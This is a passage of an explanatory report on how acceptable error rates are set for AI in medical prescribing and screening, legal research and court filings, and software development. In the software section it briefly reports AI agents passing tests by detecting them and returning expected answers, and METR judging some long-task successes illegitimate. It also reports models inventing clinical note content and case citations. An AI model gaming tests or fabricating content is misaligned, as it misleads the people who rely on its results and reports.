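In the 65 disagreements that matter for safety, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, before renewing. A second physician then reviewed these cases. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that at least one of the two physicians accepted the AI's recommendation in 97% of renewals, so neither accepted it in about 22 of the 720.

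The 97% figure is biased in the AI's favor. The second physician saw only the renewals that the first had questioned, so the second review could turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse. A second physician reviewing the other 655 would probably have questioned some of those too.

In the other 87 disagreements, the physician thought the AI had been too cautious. These took up some of a doctor's time and delayed the patient. Doctronic says it can tune the system to approve more requests, but physicians would then probably question more of the renewals. The state's office said it welcomed overcaution in a new system and was not in a hurry to reduce it. Judging a company by a single agreement rate for all decisions would encourage it to make its system less cautious, because the 87 overcautious decisions would lower its score more than the 65 potentially dangerous ones.

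Doctronic's contract contains no figure to compare with the 91%, so nobody outside the program can say whether its AI passed. The 98% figure applies to Legion, a different company with a narrower list of drugs. Doctronic's sample was also small, and its own physicians reviewed it, though the state has since started an independent evaluation.

The disagreements so far seem to have been mild. In a status report about three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page rated the reported cases from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk" and recorded no serious safety incidents. A physician approved every renewal, so these results reflect the AI and its reviewers together.

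### What an agreement rate can show

Physicians disagree with one another, which limits how often any AI can agree with them. Suppose every renewal request has a right answer, and two physicians each find it 95% of the time and err independently. They will both be right in 90.25% of cases and both wrong in 0.25%, so they will agree 90.5% of the time. An AI that never made a mistake would agree with either of them only 95% of the time, so it would almost certainly fail a 98% agreement threshold.

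An AI exactly as accurate as these physicians, with errors independent of theirs, would agree with each of them 90.5% of the time, as often as they agree with each other. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical licensing board, reports this pattern for Doctronic. The result is encouraging, but the physicians did not reach their decisions independently of the AI. They judged each request from the medical history the AI had gathered, so if it failed to ask about a new symptom, the reviewer might also approve the renewal without knowing about it. People also tend to accept a recommendation they have already seen, as the radiologists did when the sham AI missed cancers.

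A company that must reach 98% agreement can therefore do so by improving its AI, accepting only easy cases, or using reviewers who seldom object. The agreement rate does not show which it did. One safeguard would be to have some physicians decide cases without seeing the AI's answer.

The second problem is the number of cases. To exceed 98% on 250 requests, Legion's AI can have at most four disagreements, because five would give exactly 98%. With four, the 95% upper bound on the true rate of disagreement is about 3.6%, nearly twice the rate the contract seems to allow. The chance of passing depends on the true rate:

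| True rate of disagreement | Chance of passing the first 250 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 89% |
| 2% | 44% |
| 3% | 13% |
| 4% | 3% |

An AI with half the permitted rate of disagreement would still fail about one time in nine, while one with a rate of 3% would pass about one time in eight. The second stage is more informative because passing it requires at most nine disagreements in 1,000 requests, which puts the upper bound on the disagreement rate at about 1.6%.

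Neither stage provides much evidence about rare disasters. If one renewal in 1,000 would seriously harm the patient, there is only a 22% chance that the first 250 include such a case, and a 71% chance that the first 1,250 do. A reviewer would also have to recognise the harmful case. Monthly samples add evidence slowly, so reports of harm from patients and pharmacists matter more once physicians stop reviewing every renewal.

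### The call for suspension and the state's response

Before the five-month results appeared, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the state to suspend Doctronic's program immediately. In a letter of 20 April, signed by 11 of its 14 members, the board complained that it had learned of the agreement only when the system was already live. It argued that each renewal is a chance to reassess the patient, and that people who keep refilling without being reassessed may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. An agreement rate cannot settle this objection, because each renewal may look reasonable by itself while the harm builds up over many renewals.

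The state refused the next day. The two officials in charge replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the program already met the standard of care, because a physician reviewed every renewal in the first phase. They added that patients must see a physician, in person or remotely, at regular intervals. Physician review of every renewal is a good reason not to stop the first phase, but it does not show that the later phases will be safe. In a letter to the board's chair, the American College of Physicians objected that agreement rates alone do not establish that an AI is safe to use independently across real patient populations.

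In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether Doctronic's AI should have to see a patient's full health record. The AI checks a database of filled prescriptions, which does not reliably include blood pressure readings, laboratory results or a new diagnosis of kidney disease. The office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) recommends that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or book a free video visit, and ask those who refuse why. A strict requirement would shut out many of the people the service is meant to help, since an estimated 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider.

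The office argues mainly by comparing the AI with existing services. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill from the pharmacy's own records, telehealth doctors renew drugs for people they have never met, and busy clinics approve renewals in batches. Requiring Doctronic to have full records would hold it to a standard that several of these services do not meet. The office concedes that the comparison is incomplete, because past test results matter most in long-term illness and a pharmacist may know the patient. The memorandum gives no measured error rate for any of these services, so the comparison covers how much information they have rather than how often they make mistakes.

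The office was stricter about particular drugs. It proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from Doctronic's list. Before renewing certain blood thinners, the AI would have to ask about signs of bleeding, interacting drugs and planned surgery, and refer the patient to a physician if any answer was yes. The office also wanted current laboratory values on file before the AI renewed these blood thinners. This seems to conflict with its statement in the same memorandum that the list already excludes drugs requiring routine laboratory monitoring.

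The state has since removed flecainide and butalbital, a headache drug, from the list and changed the rule for leaving the first phase. Originally, 250 prescriptions of any kind were enough, so blood thinners could have left advance review after 250 renewals for allergies and high blood pressure. Now each group of medications needs 250 prescriptions, and the office still has to approve the move. If the groups are the nine drug classes in the contract, physicians will review 2,250 prescriptions before the whole list can advance.

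The office also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which denied liability for malpractice and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The cap matters to the threshold because a company that pays little for its mistakes has less reason to prevent them, however much they harm patients. The office proposed to remove the malpractice waiver and lift the cap for renewals. Nolla's contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), bars the company from disclaiming liability for physical or medical harm from its AI's output.

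Despite the dispute, Utah had by early October approved three more pilots that could eventually let AI provide care plans and medication without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*).

### An eye test with no doctor

Makers of diagnostic devices can often test them against a better standard than a colleague's opinion. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI to make a diagnosis without a doctor reading the images. It screens for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can lead to blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software recommends either a referral to an eye specialist or another test in a year.

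Michael Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) tested it on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. An independent reading centre established who had the disease from more detailed images than the software received. The targets, which the researchers set in advance, and the results were as follows:

| | Target | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
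| Specificity | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

The system beat its targets for both sensitivity and specificity, but its true sensitivity could still be below the target. About 200 participants had the disease, too few to distinguish a sensitivity of 87% from one of 84%. The specificity result does rule out a true value below its target.

The targets allow many mistakes for a device that works alone. Among 1,000 people like those in the trial, about 240 would have the disease. A system that just met the targets would miss 36 of them and refer 133 people unnecessarily, an error rate of about 17%. A system with the accuracy measured in the trial would miss about 31 and refer about 71 unnecessarily.

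Swedish physicians in the accuracy survey wanted an AI to catch at least 95% of chest-pain emergencies. A lower target of 85% is easier to justify for retinopathy because the disease usually develops over years, and a patient whom the software misses can take the test again a year later. If its misses were independent, the software would miss the same patient twice in a row less than 2% of the time. The real figure is probably higher, since whatever caused the first miss may well cause another. Many people with diabetes also skip the yearly eye examination that doctors recommend, so without the software they would often not be tested at all.

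### Breast cancer screening in Sweden

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. A randomised trial with about 106,000 women compared this with a system in which an AI scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Most women then had one reader, while those with the highest scores still had two. The hospitals delegated to the AI the decision about who needed a second reader, but it never cleared anyone by itself.

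Gommers and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the full results. The groups were almost equal in size:

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial's written threshold applied to the second row, cancers that appear between screenings. These tend to be more dangerous and include cancers that readers missed, so the researchers decided in advance that the rate with AI must not be more than 20% higher than without it. The rate was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The AI system met the threshold, but the trial did not show that it reduces the rate of these cancers.

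A threshold that permits a slightly worse result makes sense here because the AI saves so much work. In the interim results, radiologists did 44% fewer readings. The cost calculation also accepts a slightly worse result in return for savings, but most people would expect no such allowance in this setting.

The rise in sensitivity is hard to interpret. Readers with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared before the next screening. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, so most of the additional ones found were probably tumours that would not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early could save lives or lead to women being treated for cancers that would never have harmed them, and measured sensitivity would rise equally in either case.

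### False alarms from brain-bleed detectors

Some hospitals use AI to move urgent scans up the radiologist's queue. In a 2026 survey, only 18.5% of radiologists said that an AI tool for detecting brain bleeds had an acceptably low rate of false alarms.

Developers of AI that detects bleeding on head scans have typically tested it for the FDA against a goal of 80% for both sensitivity and specificity. If 100 of 1,000 scans show a bleed, a detector that just met this goal would raise 80 true alarms and 180 false ones. Real products do better. Andrew Voter and colleagues (2021) tested one on 3,605 emergency head scans, about a tenth of which showed bleeding. Its sensitivity was 92.3% and its specificity 97.7%, but nearly one in five of its alarms was still false.

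A detector can therefore pass its test comfortably and still annoy most of the radiologists who use it. The test sets a goal for specificity, but radiologists notice what share of the alarms are false. However, the survey measured dissatisfaction, not refusal to use the detector. A radiologist may find false alarms too frequent and still want the detector on, because dismissing one takes moments and leaving a bleed in the queue can be fatal.

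### Note-taking

AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the medical note, which the doctor corrects and signs. Utah's presentation to the medical board lists them among the benefits AI already offers "when done well", and doctors in many health systems use them without a staged contract.

Elham Asgari and colleagues (2025) had clinicians check 12,999 sentences in draft notes that language models had written from consultation transcripts. The models had made something up in 1.47% of the sentences, and the clinicians classed 44% of these inventions as major, meaning that they could affect diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. The notes also left out relevant information from 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. The researchers reduced these rates by changing the models' instructions, and later models may do better.

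If the inventions occur independently, a 30-sentence note has about a 36% chance of containing at least one and about an 18% chance of containing a major one. Doctors would not let a nurse renew prescriptions with that error rate. A scribe's mistakes are less harmful because the doctor was in the room and can usually spot them by reading the draft. But a wrong dose that the doctor misses becomes part of the patient's record, and the next doctor to read it did not hear the conversation. As with the fields of an invoice, different parts of the note need different thresholds, with a stricter one for drug doses than for small talk.

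Doctors seem to accept these errors to save a modest amount of time. Paul Lukac and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 physicians to one of two AI scribes or to none. One scribe cut the time its users spent on notes by about 9.5% compared with the control group, while the other made no significant difference. Physicians who used the scribes reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally". They could report only the mistakes they noticed, so the error rate in the notes they signed remains unknown.

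## Law: document review, research and court filings

Lawyers hold AI to very different standards depending on the task. Courts accept that software searching a company's files for evidence will miss a fifth or more of the relevant documents. No rule fixes how often an AI must answer a lawyer's research questions correctly. But a judge may punish a lawyer for a single invented case in a brief, even if the tool that produced it seldom makes mistakes.

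### Document review

In US lawsuits, each side must hand over "responsive" documents, meaning those that match the other side's requests. A large company may have to search millions of emails for them. In technology-assisted review (TAR), lawyers label some documents as responsive or not, and a classifier learns from those labels to rank the rest by how likely they are to be responsive. Lawyers read from the top of the ranking, and many systems keep learning from their decisions. The lawyers stop when few responsive documents are turning up, then read a random sample of the remainder to estimate how many they have missed.

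Suppose a company has 100,000 documents. Its lawyers read the 20,000 highest-ranked ones and find that 8,000 are responsive. They then sample 1,500 of the other 80,000 and find 30 responsive documents, or 2%. This suggests that about 1,600 responsive documents remain unread, so the estimated recall is 8,000/(8,000 + 1,600), or 83%. The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 78% to 88%.

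The lawyers could raise recall by reading more of the remaining documents, but they would have to read about 50 for each responsive one, compared with 2.5 so far. US federal rules limit the search to what is proportionate to the case and require only a reasonable inquiry.

Williams (2026) notes in *From Process to Evidence* that courts have accepted technology-assisted review (TAR) for over a decade based on statistics from labelled samples. A federal judge in New York approved it in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* in 2012. The same year, in *Global Aerospace v. Landow Aviation*, a Virginia judge allowed it for defendants who had proposed a recall of 75%. A 2018 order in a chicken price-fixing case described recall of roughly 70 to 80% as consistent with an adequate review, though not as proof of one. That caveat matters because recall counts every relevant document equally. The missing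 20 to 30% could include the one email that decides the case, and the party doing the search may benefit from not finding it.

Courts might have required higher accuracy from document-review software if people were more accurate without it. In a 1985 study by David Blair and M. E. Maron, lawyers who searched about 40,000 documents by keyword believed they had met their goal of finding at least 75% of the relevant ones, but they had found about 20%. In 2011 Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack compared technology-assisted review (TAR) with manual review on five search tasks from a government-run evaluation. TAR found 76.7% of the relevant documents on average, and manual review found 59.3%. Cormack had worked on one of the TAR teams, and the comparison used particularly successful teams, so it shows what good TAR can do rather than what a typical law firm achieves.

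Language models can now do the labelling. The law firm Redgrave tested one on 45,004 documents from opioid litigation and reported that it far outperformed an established process, in which TAR software ranked documents and junior lawyers decided which were responsive. An expert read a random sample of 1,000 documents and marked 73 as responsive. The established process found 47 of these, a recall of 64.4%, and the language model found 64, or 87.7%. The confidence intervals are wide, at 52% to 75% for the established process and 78% to 94% for the model. The model also selected a larger share of irrelevant documents. By the expert's judgment, 28.6% of its selection was responsive, compared with 39.2% of the lawyers' selection.

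Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, re-analysed Redgrave's data and found that the gap came mostly from who had the last word. The junior lawyers had rejected about a third of the documents that the expert considered responsive, and no ranking software could have saved those. When both tools faced the same test, recall was as follows:

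| Who decides what is responsive | TAR software | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Junior lawyers, after the software | 64% | 59.5% |
| The software alone | 97.2% | 88% |

The technology-assisted review (TAR) software scored 97.2% after training on so much human labelling that a court would probably consider the cost disproportionate. But a different TAR method, trained on only 2,000 labelled documents, roughly matched the language model. Cormack and Grossman helped develop that method, and the test covered only one, heavily publicised dispute.

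Recall in document review measures agreement with whichever reviewer's judgement counts as correct. Cormack and Grossman cite an earlier study in which two teams re-reviewed documents from a government antitrust investigation. Of the documents that either the original reviewers or a new team marked as responsive, both marked only about 16%. Software required to reach 95% recall would therefore have to agree with one reviewer far more closely than other competent reviewers do.

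The courts' reasons for accepting TAR should also apply to language models, since sampling works the same way however the software labels the documents. It is less settled how much a party must disclose about its instructions to the model, and Redgrave has kept its own instructions confidential. Redgrave's tool also had only two workable cut-offs, one strict and one liberal, so a party that wanted a recall between the two could not get it by reading further down a ranked list.

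### Error rates of legal research tools

Legal research is more open-ended than document review, because the answer may be anywhere in the law instead of in a fixed set of documents. The best-known error rates for AI legal research come from *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), a Stanford study led by Varun Magesh, which tested commercial tools that search legal databases before answering. The tools gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of queries. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of queries accurately, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered 42% accurately. These rates are now out of date. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) points out that the study predates the companies' newer products, CoCounsel and Protégé.

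AI tools did better in a test of 200 research questions written by large US law firms. Vals AI's *VLAIR* reports that three specialist products and ChatGPT were each accurate 78 to 81% of the time in July 2025. Lawyers working without generative AI reached 71%, according to a vendor's press release on Business Wire. All four tools therefore met a relative threshold of "better than a lawyer" while getting about one answer in five wrong. The lawyers may have lost marks because their short answers sometimes left out details that the law firms expected. They still did better than the AI on four of the ten question types.

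The tools scored 14 points lower on average when a question involved the law of more than one jurisdiction. Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, tested this kind of work with 1,647 yes-or-no questions about whether particular states have particular rules on unemployment insurance. They compared two commercial tools with STARA, a research system that several of them had helped build:

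| | Questions answered correctly | Share of existing rules found | Share of "yes" answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 91% | 50% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 29% | 69% |
| STARA | 83% | 87% | 76% |
| STARA, after corrections | 92% | 89% | 94% |

The commercial tools had similar overall accuracy, but Westlaw's answered yes far too often, while the Lexis tool missed seven in ten of the rules. A lawyer who wanted a list of states to investigate might prefer Westlaw's, since false leads would only waste time. However, Westlaw's tool was at a disadvantage because it accepted only 300 characters per query, so the researchers had to cut background they gave the other tools.

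The corrections in the last row show that the human baseline also contains errors. Government lawyers spend over six months a year compiling the answers used as the reference, and many of STARA's apparent mistakes were rules the lawyers had missed. Afane and colleagues rechecked only STARA's answers, so the commercial tools might also gain a few points if theirs were rechecked.

More recent tests measure what models do when no good answer exists. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, gave six language models a passage from a court opinion and several possible descriptions of the case it cited. In 1,670 of 5,314 items, none of the descriptions was right and the correct response was to say so. The models, mostly cheap recent ones on low reasoning settings, picked a wrong description in 38 to 86% of those items. Even the best of them, which was 88% accurate on the ordinary version of the test,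 often guessed when it should have declined.

Demir also tested "decision models", which give a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, chose a wrong description in 30% of the items without a right answer, compared with 38% for the best language model. But it also declined to answer 26% of the items that had a right answer, while every language model declined fewer than 8%. On these figures, replacing the best language model with Jev would avoid about 130 wrong picks and add at least 660 needless refusals. The switch makes sense if a wrong citation is more than about five times as harmful as an extra lookup. That is easily true for a brief but may not be for rough notes.

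AI is much further from completing whole legal assignments without a mistake. On Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), a test of legal work with documents and spreadsheets, the best model in November 2026, Gemini 4 Argon, passed 27% of tasks. The test derives from a benchmark by the legal AI company Harvey. *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes the benchmark's scoring as "all-pass", meaning that a model fails a task if it misses any requirement. If a task had 50 independent requirements, a model that met each one 97.4% of the time would pass only 27% of tasks. So despite the low score, a lawyer might be able to fix the model's work quickly, provided the lawyer can find the mistakes.

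### Sanctions for invented citations

*Mata v. Avianca* made the problem of fabricated citations famous. Two New York lawyers used ChatGPT to research a passenger's injury claim and filed a brief that cited at least six court decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the cases, the two lawyers submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also made up. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined them and their firm $5,000. Charlotin notes in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of such rulings, that Castel punished them for failing to check the cases and for standing by them afterwards, as well as for the original error.

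ChatGPT's average accuracy was irrelevant to that decision. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. Castel wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'", and appeals courts have since repeated the line, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). The signature covers one particular brief, so a tool's 99% accuracy rate is no help to a judge who can't find a case the brief cites.

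An invented case is also unusually clear evidence of carelessness, because anyone who tried to open it would have found that it didn't exist, whereas a lawyer can read a real decision carefully and still misunderstand it. In *Park v. Kim* (2024), a federal appeals court referred a lawyer to its disciplinary panel over one invented case. The same principle applies to better tools. Demir mentions a federal case from October 2026 in which the person who wrote the filings admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

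Penalties for false AI citations vary with the lawyer's conduct. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which a magistrate judge fined two lawyers $3,000 but spared a third, who had received the brief at the last minute and still took responsibility. In New York, a federal judge imposed sanctions that ended the case, then ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that he had given them "the runaround" over payment. A Canadian lawyer had to pay $31,150 in costs. An expert quoted in Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) called that the highest such figure in the country.

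### The duty to verify

Professional rules require lawyers to check AI output but set no acceptable error rate. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, requires lawyers to reasonably understand a tool's "capabilities and limitations". How much they must verify depends on the tool and the task, and they may verify less if earlier testing gives them a reasonable basis for relying on the results. In principle, a lawyer could therefore leave some output unchecked once they know the error rate is low enough.

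Later rules for court filings are stricter. New York's Part 161, in force since June 2026, contains a model rule that judges may adopt. It requires anyone who files a document to "carefully review" AI-assisted work and "independently ensure" that it contains no invented cases or statutes. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites another state's new rule requiring filers to verify that authorities exist and are cited accurately. California's state bar and Texas have proposed similar requirements. In effect, these rules allow no invented citations after checking, but they do not limit how often the tool may err beforehand.

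### Why lawyers still file unchecked work

Charlotin's database of AI hallucinations in legal filings grew from 116 cases in May 2025 (Willison, 2025) to 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people who represent themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. A separate British tracker has reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

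The number of new cases is now falling. Charlotin recorded 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first eight weeks of the fourth. He attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, and doesn't consider the total very large. Some recent cases may still be missing from the database. But Williams cites a study that found the share of federal complaints with apparently AI-written text rose from about 1% in 2023 to 18% in 2026, so the rate per AI-assisted filing has probably fallen faster than the number of cases.

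The database includes only errors that a court noticed and discussed, and invented cases are the easiest to notice. Demir reports that 933 of the 2,203 matters then in the database involved a real authority cited for something it does not support. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that evaluators should test for this error, because a real citation proves little unless the case supports the claim in the relevant court and at the relevant date.

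Lawyers file unchecked citations partly because skipping the check can be worth the risk. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) had eight generations of ChatGPT draft legal documents and looked up more than 8,000 of the citations. The best model, from mid-2024, invented a case or attached the wrong name to one in 1.23% of its citations. GPT-5.1, from late 2025, did so in 6.57%. If errors are independent, about 22% of briefs with 20 citations would contain at least one such error at the lower rate, and about 74% would at the higher rate.

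Suppose a lawyer who charges $300 an hour needs two minutes to look up each citation, so checking the whole brief costs $200. With the better model and a $5,000 fine, the expected penalty for not checking is $1,100 if courts catch every bad brief, but $110 if they catch one in ten. A lawyer who expected the lower penalty and cared only about the fine would skip the check. The client, the opponent and the judge would then bear the consequences, as employers do when workers delegate without checking. Courts therefore have reason to impose a stricter threshold than some lawyers would choose.

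Many lawyers probably don't make this calculation. Some have told judges that they ran out of time, and automation bias makes a fluent brief with plausible citations seem not to need checking. A policy requiring checks may not be enough. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* (2026), a lawyer filed invented citations despite the firm's written policy requiring independent verification. People without a lawyer often don't know that AI can invent cases, and can't afford the commercial databases that lawyers use to check citations.

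Checking whether a case exists is becoming easier. Free Law Project, the nonprofit that published Hicks's guide, offers a free lookup tool, and developers can use its software to check every citation in a brief against a database of more than 18 million citations. But the tool doesn't check whether a case supports the argument, and Hicks notes that even strong models sometimes produce drafts that give up points a client did not need to concede. A lawyer has to know the client's case to catch those concessions.

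AI can help check citations in legal briefs, though it raises many false alarms. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and asked AI systems to find them. GPT-5, with search tools, caught 84% of the errors overall but only 53% of wrong page references. Its combined score implies that about three in five of its alarms were false. A quarter of the citations in the test contained an error. Errors are rarer in real briefs, so the share of false alarms would probably be higher there.

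### Failure rates by task

Williams, who works for a New York appellate court, argues that the duty to verify AI output is hard to carry out because lawyers lack the evidence to decide what to check. They need to know how often a tool fails at a particular task, how serious the failures are and how likely a reviewer is to notice them. Studies of legal AI mostly measure only how often tools fail, for a few products at one point in time. New York's official guidance calls for error rates and independent testing, but relies on training, checklists and human review when these are unavailable. Legal aid organisations are supposed to measure their own error rates, although they have little money or technical expertise.

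Williams wants shared tests that report failures by task, and software that lets an organisation run the same tests on its own documents. Users could then set a separate threshold for each task. For example, they might accept more doubtful citations in a memo that explores an argument than in a brief for a judge. New York's courts already distinguish between tasks for their own judges and staff. They have declared general-purpose AI unsuitable for legal research and writing, but treat translation and transcription as less sensitive.

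Lawyers and computer scientists have produced this kind of evidence together for document review. Williams doubts that the same methods will work for drafting, because each generated document is unique and checking it properly may take as long as writing it. Uniqueness seems less of an obstacle than Williams suggests. Every insurance claim is unique too, and Liu and colleagues obtained a useful error rate by counting errors across hundreds of documents. A lawyer can't use such a rate to show that a particular brief is correct, but can use it to decide where to spend checking time.

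Omissions are harder to catch than bad citations. A lawyer reviewing a draft can look up every case it cites, but can find a controlling decision that the AI missed only by doing the research again. To avoid that work, the lawyer would need to know how often the tool misses such decisions, and measuring that requires test questions with known answers.

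## Software: what developers delegate and what they check

Programmers can often check whether AI-written code works by running it, while lawyers have no equivalent test for whether the AI missed a case. This is a large part of why software developers tolerate error rates that would end a pilot program for AI prescribing.

### Why software tolerates frequent errors

Most software projects have automated tests, short programs that run the main code on known inputs and compare the results with the right answers. Rerunning them takes almost no effort, so checking is worthwhile under the insurer's formula even when errors are rare.

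Developers can usually undo mistakes that get past the tests, because they keep every version of their code. They propose each change as a pull request, a set of edits that colleagues can review before anyone merges it into the main code. If a merged change causes trouble, someone can revert it to restore the earlier version.

When tests reliably expose failures, a failed attempt by an AI agent uses little more than computing time, so developers can let the agent try again. If an agent finishes a task half the time, five independent attempts would produce a working solution 97% of the time. Real attempts are less independent than that. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, describes how GPT-5 did on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them,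 always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed third, five attempts raise its overall success rate from 50% to about 66%, and more attempts cannot raise it above 67%.

A company that relied on tests alone would count some unacceptable AI-written code as finished, because tests catch only what somebody thought to test. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that human maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real programming problems, because the code was poor or ignored the project's conventions. An agent can also pass a test without doing the job, for instance by writing code that detects the test and returns the expected answer. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's reviewers found that at least 16% of apparent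 successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate.

### Error budgets

Teams that run websites and online services set written limits on failure long before AI wrote any of the code. Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of the company's book on reliability, argues that beyond a certain point extra reliability makes a service worse for its users because it delays new features and raises costs. Users seldom notice the gain, since their phone or mobile network fails more often than the service does. Google therefore tries to make each service reliable enough, "but no more reliable than it needs to be".

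A team sets a target for its service, such as being available 99.9% of the time. The remaining 0.1% is the error budget, which allows about 43 minutes of failure in 30 days. A 99.99% target would allow about four minutes. In Datadog's *Solving Reliability Fears With Service Level Objectives*, a Google engineer explains that costs rise exponentially as a team approaches 100%.

The budget also settles arguments between developers, who want to release new features, and operations staff, who want nothing to break. *SRE book notes embracing risk* describes it as an objective measure of how unreliable a service may be in one quarter, which keeps politics out of the negotiation. Developers can keep releasing until the budget runs out, when they typically stop adding features and work on reliability.

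An error budget limits total failure, so the share of changes that can fail depends on how many changes a team makes. Suppose a bad change takes a service down for five minutes before someone reverts it. A 99.9% uptime target then allows eight bad changes a month. A team that releases 400 changes a month can let 2% of them fail. If AI doubles that to 800 changes, only 1% can fail, even though each failure is no more serious than before. Faster recovery can help the team more than a more accurate AI. If the team learns to revert a bad change within one minute, the same target allows 43 failures a month, or about 5% of the 800 changes.

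This calculation works for failures that end when service is restored, but not for a leak of customers' records, because a leak may take only seconds and reverting the change can't undo it.

### How long a task AI can finish

METR's time horizons are the best-known measure of how much programming work an agent can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defines an AI's 50% time horizon as the length of task the AI completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. The time horizon reflects a task's difficulty, not how long the agent runs, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

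METR pays skilled programmers and other specialists to attempt most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a human time t, the curve gives the agent's chance of success as

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^k)

Here h is the 50% horizon, and k determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives p = 0.8. Metavert lists these values from METR's data file, as it stood in October 2026:

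| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours |

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate. Raising that rate from 50% to 80% shortens the horizon to between about a quarter and a tenth of its length. It can also change which model looks better. Claude Opus 4.6 had nearly twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon, although the confidence intervals are wide enough that either model could be ahead on both measures.

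Few people would delegate important work to something that fails one time in five. METR publishes no 99% horizon, but the formula can be extended to show roughly what one would look like. For the early Mythos Preview, k is about 0.8, which gives:

| Required success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 17.4 hours |
| 80% | 3.1 hours |
| 90% | 1.1 hours |
| 95% | 27 minutes |
| 99% | 3 minutes |

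The last three rows are extrapolations, and METR gives good reasons for not publishing such figures. Measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones would distort the result. If a design mistake made one task in a hundred impossible, even a perfect agent would score only 99%. The curve also seems to have the wrong shape for short tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that 2-minute tasks are hardly easier for an AI than 30-minute ones. The bottom two rows fall within that range or at its edges, so they show how fast the horizon shrinks but are not reliable predictions for a particular model.

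METR updated its chart on 20 November 2026 with longer, more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If the 80% horizon is still four to ten times shorter, it is now about four to ten hours.

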